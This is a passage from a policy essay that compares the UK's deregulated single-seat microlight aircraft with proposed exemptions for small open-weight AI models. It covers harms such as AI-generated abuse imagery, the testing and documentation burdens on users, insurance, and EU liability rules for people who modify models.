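That fall doesn't necessarily mean offenders made fewer still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and the same must apply to still images. Analysts also record an item as AI-generated only when its source or the data attached to the file indicates that it is, so they probably miss some. The IWF has since found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a headline in its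 *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

The IWF writes that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders. These systems run offline, and nobody moderates the results. Some offender forums ban members who try to use commercial online services, for fear that the authorities will trace them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, some of which could reproduce the likeness of children whose abuse the authorities had already identified.

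This is weaker evidence about sub-threshold models than the Oxford study provides. The charity doesn't divide the 8,029 items by model, withholds the names of some models and gives no figures for training compute. Open models also aren't always small. But offenders can make their custom versions on ordinary home computers, so many of the underlying models are probably below the EU's higher threshold.

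The victims did not consent. The charity describes a woman in her twenties who suffered abuse between the ages of three and eight, and whose images offenders have since used to train freely available models. Other victims have never had contact with an offender. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from a service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

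### Cyberattacks with open models

Companies and public bodies are also third parties when attackers use AI against them. Attackers might combine automated tools with cheap open models or with illicit access to commercial ones. An attack would count as harm from a sub-threshold model only if investigators could identify the model the attackers used and show that it fell below the threshold.

### Risk beyond existing tools

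Supporters of an exemption can reply that a model should be judged by the harm it adds to what people could do without it, rather than by the total harm people do with it. If an offender would have made the same image with other software, withholding the model would not have protected anyone.

The figures for child abuse imagery give this argument some support. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) counts 491 IWF reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the charity's total of confirmed reports for 2025 as 312,030, up from 291,730. AI imagery therefore appeared in about one report in 635 and accounts for only 298 of the 20,300 additional reports. Even allowing for AI images that analysts did not recognise, most of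 the problem probably has other causes.

Faked sexual images also existed before these models, and Hawkins and colleagues note that people used to make them with Photoshop. But Photoshop takes skill and time for each picture, whereas a deepfake variant can produce any number of images once trained. Commercial AI services aren't a full substitute either, because their filters often make such images harder to create.

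New open models seem to have added to the harm. People began creating deepfake variants faster after Flux came out in August 2024. IWF points out that the jump in AI-generated abuse videos came in a year when many more open-source video models became available. Neither comparison proves that the new models caused the increase, since demand was already rising and analysts may have changed where they searched. But earlier tools could not easily produce realistic videos of events that never happened, so offenders probably would not have made thousands of them without the new models.

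The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. Once several good image models are freely available, one more of the same quality may add very little harm. A developer could honestly make that argument for every release while the total harm continued to grow. If each new model increased harm by 5 per cent over what the existing ones allow, no single release would look important, but 15 releases would more than double the harm.

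The added-risk test therefore works differently for one model than for a whole class. Officials deciding whether to allow a particular release should compare it with what people can already download. To decide whether to exempt every model below a threshold, they should estimate how much harm all the models released under that exemption would add. The CAA made this second kind of decision when it judged the third-party risk of single-seat microlights as a class.

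The same test has to include benefits. Hawkins and colleagues list architecture, animation, education and advertising among the legitimate uses of image models. At the time of their study, the two most popular Stable Diffusion models together had about five million downloads a month on Hugging Face alone, while the 15 million downloads of deepfake variants accumulated over more than two years. Download counts are a poor measure of use, but these figures are at least consistent with most people using the models for something other than deepfakes.

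### Which uses resemble solo flight

A use of AI resembles solo flight if the person who could get hurt has chosen to use the model, understands roughly what could go wrong and can stop using it. Many everyday uses meet these conditions, but many others do not, even with the same model.

| Use of a small model | Who may be harmed | Closest case in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a story or sorting one's own notes | Hardly anyone | Solo flight, but much safer |
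| Getting advice on one's own money or health | The user | Solo flight, if the user knows how often the model is wrong |
| Helping a friend to fill in a tax return | The friend | Carrying a passenger |
| Answering a company's customers | The customers | Carrying fare-paying passengers |
| Making sexual images of a real person | The person shown | Harming someone on the ground, but on purpose |

Advice is the hardest case. A pilot has had training and holds a licence, but anyone, including a child, can download a model. Adults who have never seen a model give a wrong answer in confident language may not realise the risk they are taking. Even so, if a model gives bad advice about the user's own savings, the loss falls mainly on the user, who chose to rely on it.

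The conditions of the SSDR exemption are difficult to copy for AI models. A microlight's single seat physically rules out passengers on every flight. Nothing in model weights restricts their use to the person who downloaded them, and the same file can help a user write a story or fake a picture of a neighbour. An exemption could cover only certain uses, but the developer would have to publish the weights without knowing how people would use them.

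Users are already responsible for some of the worst uses of AI. It is a crime in the UK to make, possess or distribute child abuse imagery, whether or not AI produced it, yet offenders have still made thousands of such images. The threat of punishment may deter some people, but it works less well on those who expect to remain anonymous. A pilot who flies dangerously risks a crash whether or not anyone identifies them.

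Limiting an AI exemption to non-commercial use would protect customers, as the same limit does in aviation. For instance, a company that used a small model to assess loan applications would still have to meet the ordinary rules. But the limit would do little for victims of deepfakes, because people can make and share deepfakes without charging for them.

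## What an owner must be able to judge and to pay for

Making users responsible for a product protects other people only if users can judge whether it is safe and can pay when it causes harm. SSDR owners get some of the knowledge they need to judge safety from training for a pilot's licence, and their compulsory insurance provides money for people they injure. By contrast, anyone can download an AI model without being trained to use it, and American insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

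### The owner's checks

An SSDR owner has to know what the aircraft weighs. In the BMAA's example, a two-seat Pegasus Quantum has a maximum take-off weight of 409 kg, which must come down to 300 kg if an owner converts it to a single-seater. A pilot who weighs 85 kg, including clothes, helmet and headset, could then carry only 20 kg (28 litres) of fuel. A 95 kg pilot could carry only 14 litres, and a 105 kg pilot none.

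The margin is so small that a modest error in the empty weight matters. If this aircraft weighed 5 per cent more than its stated empty weight of 195 kg, the fuel allowance would fall by half. An owner who trusted the stated figure and took 28 litres would be almost 10 kg over the limit, and so outside the exemption. The BMAA's warning about manufacturers' optimistic figures therefore matters legally as well as practically. Owners need no official weight schedule, but the BMAA tells them to know the weight and balance reasonably accurately.

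Some aircraft have to stay well below 300 kg. The designer may have set a lower maximum, and exceeding it can reduce the structure's safety margin. The stalling speed may also be too high at 300 kg. Stalling speed rises with the square root of weight, so an aircraft that stalls at 37 knots at 300 kg would have to weigh no more than 300 × (35/37)², or about 268 kg, to meet the 35-knot limit. That 32 kg reduction is more than the weight of all the fuel in the Quantum example.

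Measuring the stalling speed takes some skill. A pilot who slows down too quickly can usually reach a lower speed before the stall, which makes the result look better than it should. The airspeed indicator may also be wrong, so the owner has to calibrate it, and the BMAA's technical office can advise on how. Owners can't rely on published figures instead, because these can differ. For the Kolb FireFly, a magazine's test flight gave a stalling speed of 27 miles an hour, while the manufacturer's description put it at about 30, as the AAIB noted after the Luffenhall crash. Both are far below the legal limit of 40, but the same discrepancy could decide whether an aircraft that stalls closer to the limit qualifies.

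Owners must keep separate log books for the airframe, each engine and each variable-pitch propeller. They must also do the maintenance themselves or find someone competent to do it.

### Nobody checks before the first flight

An owner can register an SSDR and fly it without any formal check that it fits the definition. In *SSDR rules*, a discussion on the Light Aircraft Association's forum from when the limit was 115 kg, one participant asked what would stop him registering a plank of wood as an aeroplane, and another replied "Self preservation". Tony Bishop of e-Go aeroplanes, which was developing an aircraft for the class, wrote that in practice nobody tested compliance unless the owner crashed.

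Self-preservation is a poor safeguard when the owner misjudges the danger. In January 2022, a Kolb Twinstar veered right on take-off near St Albans and climbed so slowly that it narrowly missed a person on the ground, two buildings and some power lines. The engine overheated and stopped at about 100 feet, and the pilot injured his back in the crash. He reported that something had restricted the controls, but the AAIB (2022) found no restriction and thought he had probably been flying just above stalling speed, where the controls respond poorly. It also found the aircraft in poor general condition, and the pilot could not provide evidence of regular maintenance.

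A yearly inspection might have caught the aircraft's poor condition, though investigators could not explain why the engine overheated. This accident doesn't show how many other SSDRs are in a similar state, but it is a clear example of an owner failing to do the inspector's job, and it nearly hurt someone else.

Inspecting an aircraft doesn't show whether the pilot is ready to fly it. Pilots have crashed on their first flights in unfamiliar SSDRs, but this also happens under the permit system. The AAIB's *Team Minimax 93, G-CBPL* (2013) describes an owner who was preparing an aircraft for a permit when it spun into the ground, seriously injuring him. He had 363 flying hours, mostly in flexwings, but none on the Minimax, which had conventional controls. Pilots who change between these control systems must now train with an instructor first.

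### What the pilot's licence adds

The usual route to a microlight licence takes at least 25 hours of flight training, including ten hours of supervised solo flying and five of navigation. According to CAA guidance (2026), applicants must be at least 17, declare that they are medically fit and pass a flying test. They also take five written exams, on air law, human performance, weather, navigation and the technical side of aircraft.

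A student can get a restricted licence after 15 hours of flying. Its holder must stay within eight nautical miles of the take-off site, fly only in good visibility and, at first, carry nobody except an instructor. A restricted licence for a powered parachute, which hangs under a fabric canopy, can take as little as four hours. FLYER's *Microlight takeoff* puts the full cost of an unrestricted microlight licence at £7,000 to £9,500, so a new pilot may spend more on learning to fly than many people would on a computer to run AI models.

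Pilots normally keep their rating by flying at least 12 hours every two years, including an hour with an instructor. But the BMAA (2025) told members that those who fly only SSDRs can skip the hour with an instructor. So pilots whose aircraft need no inspection can also go without an instructor regularly observing their flying.

The licence deals mainly with the pilot's handling and decisions, which cause most microlight accidents. It does much less to prepare an owner to assess a new wing or judge whether a damaged strut will hold. Only one of the five exams covers the aircraft itself, and passing it does not qualify an owner as an engineer.

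### Compulsory aircraft insurance

An SSDR owner whose aircraft damages someone's house can be liable without having been careless, so the law also requires enough insurance to pay a substantial claim. The UK has kept and amended the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), which sets the minimum cover by aircraft weight. An aircraft below 500 kg needs third-party cover of at least 750,000 special drawing rights per accident, a unit the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies. The CAA's *Minimum Insurance levels* (2020) puts this at about £0.8 million at the August 2020 exchange rate.

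The minimum for the heaviest airliners is 700 million units, more than 900 times the microlight minimum. Non-commercial microlights need no cover for war or terrorism. The compulsory third-party cover doesn't pay for the SSDR pilot's own injuries, which fits the idea that the pilot accepts that risk.

The CAA checks insurance when someone first registers an aircraft and whenever the registered owner changes. Some brokers send it data every month, and it aims to verify the cover of other private aircraft every three or four years. Knowingly flying without enough insurance is an offence. An owner could let a policy lapse between checks, but the CAA has a register of aircraft and owners to work from.

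Insurance can also encourage care, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge more for an inexperienced pilot or refuse to cover an aircraft in bad condition. If it asks the right questions, the insurer does a little of what the official inspector used to do.

### Testing an AI model

An AI user who took over the developer's responsibility would need tests that match the intended use, good documentation, and the skill and time to use both. These needs are easy to meet for some purposes, such as drafting a story, where the user can read the result and throw it away. They are much harder to meet when the model answers hundreds of questions that nobody reviews.

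To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, a user has to check about 3,000 answers, even if none contains a serious mistake. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many without failing. At five minutes per answer, the checking takes 250 hours, ten times the minimum flight training for an unrestricted microlight licence. The test questions must also resemble the real ones, and the user may have to start again after giving the model new tools or further training.

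Professionals struggle with this too. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues spent early 2025 interviewing 19 people who built products on existing AI models. Twelve began with informal trials of the model, which they called "vibe checks". Thirteen had tried automated tests, but one described standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product. When tests revealed a problem, teams often couldn't tell whether it came from the model, their instructions to it or the system that looked up information for it, so they didn't know what to fix.

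The researchers defend informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models, and skilled people can learn a lot from such checks. Their sample was small, and most participants used models over the internet rather than downloading them. But the participants were checking models as part of their jobs, often with help from lawyers, doctors or other specialists. A typical home user has less time and nobody to ask. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite a survey at Microsoft in which only about 36 per cent of teams had proper ways to evaluate their AI products, so a large company's resources don't guarantee good testing.

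Users could use a stronger AI model to grade the answers, as three of the 19 did. This could greatly reduce the 250 hours of reading, but someone would still have to check that the grader detects the mistakes that matter.

After finding a fault, an owner still has to get it fixed. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) examined 840 problem reports from 31 open-source software projects that reused AI models. Problems involving the models took significantly longer to resolve than other problems. An aircraft owner can usually replace a cracked bolt, but a fault in a model may have no single part to replace.

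### What the documentation leaves out

Developers usually publish an open-weight model with a model card, which describes what the model does, how they tested it and what its limits are. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75 per cent of the cards had some safety information. Only 21 per cent of the models came with an acceptable-use policy.

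Safety information was often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, and did not describe the tests or the failures they had revealed. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest. Users could not always tell whether a developer had trained a model on another model's outputs, which might have passed on the other model's faults.

Documentation looks much thinner across a wider range of models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a documentation tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the tool found 19.5 per cent of the information it looked for in model cards. It found a safety-risk assessment for 9.8 per cent of models and a statement of limitations for 16.7 per cent. The tool may have missed information in ordinary text, so these figures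 probably understate what a patient reader could find. Chae and colleagues' 75 per cent overstates it, because they looked for safety-related words, which can appear in a card without any useful safety information.

Smaller studies from 2025 had similar findings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65 per cent of 100 model cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90 per cent described the model's structure and computing requirements. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), cards largely omit detailed discussion of risks, and some advise users to carry out further risk assessments themselves. The user is then in much the same position as a FireFly builder, whose kit comes without a flight manual.

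Chae and colleagues point out that the duties to disclose safety risks in the EU and California apply mainly to models above the higher compute thresholds, so sub-threshold models have the fewest such duties. An exemption could make a basic safety card a condition of release. Their proposed template covers which earlier models influenced the new one, where its safety behaviour came from and how it performed in safety tests. A card would cost a developer much less than official approval, and would spare thousands of users from each trying to work out the same facts.

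Better model cards and tests help only people who want to avoid causing harm. Knowing a model's error rate wouldn't stop someone who downloaded it to make sexual images of a neighbour.

### Users who cannot pay

Liability is a weaker incentive for people with little to lose. Nobody can pay more than they have, and a person whom the victim can't identify pays nothing. If a precaution reduces the chance of harm by *p*, a user expects it to save

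*p* × *q* × the smaller of the harm and the user's assets,

where *q* is the chance that the victim can identify the user and win a claim.

Suppose a mistake by an AI system would cause £1 million of harm, and a £3,000 test would cut the chance of that mistake by one percentage point. The test is worth doing because it prevents £10,000 of harm on average. The table shows whether different users would pay for it if they cared only about their own money.

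| Hypothetical user | Most the user could pay | Chance of a successful claim | Expected saving | Pays for the £3,000 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | £1 million | 100% | £10,000 | Yes |
| Individual | £50,000 | 100% | £500 | No |
| Large company, hard to identify | £1 million | 20% | £2,000 | No |
| Individual, hard to identify | £50,000 | 20% | £100 | No |

If a user with £50,000 causes a loss of £1 million, the victim recovers only 5 per cent of it, even when the user loses everything. If the damages were £10 million, the user would still lose only £50,000.

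A pilot with no money to pay damages still has a reason to be careful, because an accident could kill them, whereas most AI users don't face that risk. Many people do care about hurting others, and criminal penalties can deter those who have no money, but a user who isn't identified can't be prosecuted or sued.

Compulsory insurance solves part of the problem. If the individual in the table had £800,000 of cover, about the minimum for a microlight in 2020, the test would save the insurer £8,000 on average. If the insurer took £5,000 off the premium for users who ran the test, those users would save £2,000 after paying for the test, and the insurer would save £3,000. This works only if the insurer can confirm that the user ran the test properly. It doesn't work for people who hide their identity, and insurers generally won't pay for harm that a policyholder causes on purpose.

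Moving liability from developers to users can leave victims worse off, even when the user is clearly at fault, because the user may be hard to find or unable to pay. Some developers may be too, since a student can publish a model, but a company that has released a widely used one is often easier to find and better able to pay.

### AI insurance in 2026

In the United States, insurers have spent 2026 removing AI from existing policies. Many businesses hold commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Most older policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered it. In January, a company called ISO, which writes standard policy terms, made three exclusions available to insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes:

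- The broadest ends cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
- A narrower one ends cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- The third ends cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these terms or their own equivalents. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. One filing can apply to many policies or to few, so the count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

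The exclusions can affect firms that don't think of themselves as AI companies. A paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells software for investigating workplace accidents, gives the example of an employer that uses AI to investigate an accident. If the AI's output contributes to a later injury, the insurer might refuse to pay because the loss arose from generative AI.

Not every insurer has adopted an exclusion. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. A business with such a policy may be covered, but it could have to argue the point after an accident. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes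 in services such as accounting.

Replacement cover has been slower to arrive. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaced the cover these exclusions removed. Some AI-specific policies exist, but Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist, said in November that most companies had not bought one. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits if they see the lack of evidence as a problem, but her account fits the filings.

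In the EU, California and New York, developers of AI models above a compute threshold must document, test and report. The thresholds don't require users to buy insurance, though users may still need it because of what they are doing. A pilot who plans a flight with an AI model, for instance, must still insure the aircraft.

If lawmakers wanted AI users to carry insurance as SSDR owners do, businesses would be the easiest place to start, because they are easy to trace and often have an insurer already. The minimum cover could depend on the use, and be higher for a model that assesses patients than for one that sorts invoices. But if insurers wouldn't sell the cover, requiring it would amount to a ban. The aviation regulation addresses a similar problem by letting the UK government modify the rules on how operators prove that they have cover if the insurance market fails in exceptional circumstances.

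## Who is responsible after a modification

An SSDR owner can fit a bigger engine or redesign the tail without asking anyone, as long as the aircraft stays within the category. The owner of a two-seat microlight needs approval even to install a radio. People who download an open-weight AI model can, like the SSDR owner, alter it without permission, but they can also pass the altered version to thousands of others. If that version then hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether it is still the original developer's product.

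### Modifications with and without a permit

According to the BMAA's *Modifications* (2013), any modification takes a permit aircraft away from its approved design, so an owner who makes one without approval may no longer fly the aircraft on its permit, even for the check flight to renew it. The CAA's *Minor Modifications and Minor Repairs* requires approval even for minor changes, which it defines as having no appreciable effect on airworthiness.

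The amount of work depends on how familiar the change is.

| Type of modification | Example | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved option | An item on the manufacturer's list for that type | Follow the manufacturer's instructions exactly and have an inspector sign the log book |
| Standard minor | A common radio installation | Complete a checklist with an inspector and send it to the BMAA |
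| Series | A repeat of a change approved on another aircraft | Apply, but without a technical justification |
| One-off | The owner's own idea | Apply with a technical justification and name an inspector to oversee the work |

A series modification must be identical to the first one, and the BMAA's *Series Major Modifications* requires a new approval for any difference. According to the BMAA application form, approval may take a long time and is not guaranteed. Owners who want to fly in the meantime must remove the modification. Some changes need inspections while the work is under way, which are no longer possible once the owner has finished.

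Raising an aircraft's weight limit is similar. According to the BMAA's *600kg* (2024), an owner who wants to fly certain SkyRangers at a higher weight must apply, pay a fee, change the placards and have an inspector sign an updated weight report. An Ikarus C42 may also need stronger undercarriage bolts. The CAA requires owners to follow this process even if they believe the type could safely carry more.

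None of these approvals applies to an SSDR. The radio must be of an approved kind, but the owner can install it without approval. This freedom can make an aircraft safer as well as more dangerous. The BMAA warns that the Sirocco, the type whose tailplane failed in 2004, is still dangerous unless suitably modified. A Sirocco owner can now make that modification without approval, but nobody has to check that it works.

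### Turning a two-seater into a single-seater

Some owners leave the permit system by converting a light two-seater into a single-seater. The owner has to make the second seat unusable, not just fly alone, because the law requires an aircraft designed to carry one person.

An owner can convert a two-seat microlight into a single-seater by removing the passenger's harness, since every occupant must have one. An owner who keeps the harness to hold luggage or ballast must alter it so that it can't hold a passenger. Removing the seat is a more obvious method, but the BMAA warns that the seat may be part of the aircraft's main structure or may stop loose objects from jamming the controls.

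The owner must then tell the CAA's aircraft register what has changed and give the new maximum take-off weight, usually 300 kg. That limit leaves little weight for fuel in many converted two-seaters. The CAA revokes the Permit to Fly, and the owner can then modify the aircraft freely.

Restoring the second seat is harder, because the owner needs a new permit and the BMAA does not guarantee that one will be available. For some types, the BMAA may refer the owner to the company that holds the design approval. It advises anyone who might want to convert back to avoid changes that are irreversible or unlikely to be approved, to follow the approved maintenance schedule, and to keep detailed log books and receipts for parts. Those records matter because the aircraft may have had no official inspections while it was deregulated.

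Any change that takes an aircraft out of the exempt category, such as restoring the seat, brings back the requirement for prior approval. Suppose an SSDR stalls at 33 knots and its owner shortens the wings to make it faster. If the wing keeps the same general shape, cutting its area by 12 per cent raises the stalling speed to about 35.2 knots. That is just over the limit, so the owner can't legally fly the aircraft without a permit.

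An SSDR remains exempt after a modification of any size if the resulting aircraft is within the limits. An owner can therefore rebuild most of it without approval, but even a small change can end the exemption for an aircraft already at a limit.

### Three ways to change an AI model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far fewer examples than the original developer used. This adjusts the model's weights and can teach it a specialised task, such as drafting legal documents or writing in a minority language. It can also have side effects, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that training on common, harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. A fine-tuner may therefore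 make a model less safe without meaning to.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure, for instance by averaging them. It needs no new training data and very little computing power. The merged model may have some of each original's skills, but nobody can assume that it has kept their safety behaviour, and the original developers have not tested the combination.

Giving a model tools doesn't change its weights, but it changes what a mistake can do. A model that only writes text might wrongly recommend deleting a folder, and the user could ignore it. If someone has connected the model to a program that manages files, the same mistake can delete the folder.

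People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is much easier than removing a closed model's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The EU test for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

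A third of the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A fine-tuner who adjusted all the weights would reach that after about 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels, would take only 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the amount needed.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead sets the cutoff for becoming a provider at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. In the example, a fine-tuner who couldn't estimate the original compute would become a provider after about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

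A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's systemic risks. This is because the Commission considers that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect those risks.

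Most modifications fall well below the test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), infers that the original provider otherwise remains responsible for compliance, even though it didn't make the change. Orrick sees a likely exception where the modifier markets the new version under its own name or trademark.

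The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wrote that it might change its approach as the technology develops, but there is no sign that it has revised the one-third figure. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, since the Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025.

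Unlike the SSDR limits, the one-third test measures the size of the change rather than the result, so it misses some of the most harmful modifications. Training one of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues studied takes far less than a third of the original model's compute. Merging models would rarely meet the test either, unless officials counted the compute used to train the added model. Adding tools requires no training, so it falls outside the test, although a company that builds a model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

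### "Substantial modification" in EU liability law

The EU has a different test for compensation. Under its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, counts as a manufacturer and can be strictly liable. The directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

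If product safety rules already define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the level of risk.

These conditions do not depend on how much compute a modification uses. Someone who spends a few hours fine-tuning a storytelling model to recommend medicines could become a manufacturer. Teaching the model Welsh could be a much larger project, but it might not make the model any more dangerous, and so might not make the fine-tuner a manufacturer.

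Under the first condition, a developer that foresees medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment makes it less likely that the fine-tuner will count as a manufacturer, and so may leave itself as the more obvious defendant. This seems to give developers a reason to keep their assessments vague. But a court must also consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective, so a developer could not avoid responsibility just by leaving an obvious use out of its assessment.

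The law is also unclear about when a change to an open-weight model is outside the developer's control. The Directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and many open-weight licences allow anyone to modify the model. An injured person could argue that the developer consented to every change the licence permits. The developer could reply that general permission is not consent to a particular change it never saw. If the court agreed with the injured person, the developer could not escape liability by showing that a substantial modification had introduced the defect after release.

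### A developer, a fine-tuner, an app maker and a user

Suppose a company publishes a small general-purpose model. A second company fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of pharmacy leaflets to make it answer questions about medicines more briefly. A third builds the new version into an app for people caring for relatives. A woman uses the app to ask how much of a painkiller to give her father, who has kidney disease. The original model would have asked about other illnesses first, but the fine-tuned one doesn't. It gives the standard adult dose, she follows its advice, and her father ends up in hospital.

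Although the developer could not have foreseen this particular app, it could have expected someone to fine-tune the model for medical work, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives medical note-taking as an ordinary use of open-weight models. It could also have known that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less cautious. With little effort, it could have included a clear warning and a set of test questions in the model's documentation.

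The fine-tuner was in a better position to notice the problem because it had both versions of the model. It could have put 200 medical questions to each and compared the answers. At five minutes per answer, that would have taken about 33 hours.

The app maker knew the most about how people would use the answers. It could have added a question about kidney disease before the app gave a dose, which might take a programmer and a pharmacist two days each. If 10,000 users each spent five minutes checking with a pharmacist instead, they would spend 833 hours in total, and they would have to check again for the next medicine. The woman could have read the leaflet in the packet, but she used the app because she expected it to give the right answer.

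The fine-tuner and the app maker could therefore have prevented this injury most easily. This conclusion changes if the fault began elsewhere. The last column of the table assumes that all three companies acted commercially.

| Where the fault began | Who could have prevented it most cheaply | Who would probably be liable under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The original model had learned a wrong dose | The developer, for every later version at once | Developer and app maker |
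| Fine-tuning stopped the model from asking about illnesses | The fine-tuner or the app maker | Fine-tuner and app maker, perhaps also the developer |
| The app added an out-of-date list of doses | The app maker | App maker |
| The app was right, but the user misread it | The user | None of the companies |

The fine-tuner used less than a millionth of the original training compute, so it would not become a provider under the Commission's guidelines, but it could still be a manufacturer under the Directive.

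When several companies are liable, the father can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the others. His daughter's failure to read the leaflet would not reduce his compensation, because she is neither the injured person nor someone he is responsible for. If she had taken the painkiller herself, a court could have reduced her compensation for carelessness.

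Two limits on the Directive could still defeat the claim. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which might protect a hobbyist who published the fine-tuned version. Under the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, information is also not a product, so the father would have to show that the app was defective, not just that it passed on bad information.

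If the law moved all responsibility to the user, the father could claim only from his daughter. She was the least able to discover the fault, and she may be unable to pay.

### Control after release, and foresight before it

Developers can fairly object to being held liable for other people's changes. Once the weights are public, a developer can't see who uses them or what for, as Tse and colleagues point out, and it can't stop a careless modification. An aircraft maker would not expect to be liable because an owner had replaced a sound strut with a weak one. Liability for every altered version could also discourage companies from publishing small models that do a lot of good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

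But developers publish weights knowing that people will modify them, and some already test what modified versions can do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it adapted versions for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers of open-weight models do extra testing because people will modify them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tests for worst-case misuse among its priorities. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers should act on warning signs at lower levels of capability than closed developers, because they will have few ways to intervene later.

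Some precautions are also possible only before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Users can't take this precaution, and a developer with no liability would have less reason to.

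Much of this disagreement is about how specifically a developer must be able to foresee a harm. A developer can't predict which medicine app will fail or whose face will appear in a deepfake, but it can predict that people will fine-tune a general model for medical advice and an image model for sexual pictures. It seems reasonable to hold developers responsible for faults in the original model and for failing to take easy precautions against common kinds of modification. Modifiers would be responsible for the new faults they introduce. A small developer should not have to test every possible change. Because the available tests are still unreliable, a developer that tested carefully and missed a fault should be treated more leniently than one that didn't test at all.

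The second-seat rule also suggests a simpler boundary for modifiers than a share of compute. People who alter a model only for their own use would need no approval, like SSDR owners who alter their own aircraft. New duties would begin when they offered the altered model, or a service built on it, to someone else. The Product Liability Directive comes close to this, but it applies only to commercial supply, so it could miss a deepfake variant that a hobbyist gives away, even if thousands of people download it.

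## Tracing, grounding and correcting aircraft and copied models

Some faults become apparent only after a product is in use. If a microlight turns out to be dangerous, the authorities can usually find its owner and ground the aircraft, even if no official approved it beforehand. An AI developer has similar control over a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

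### Finding an aircraft and learning what went wrong

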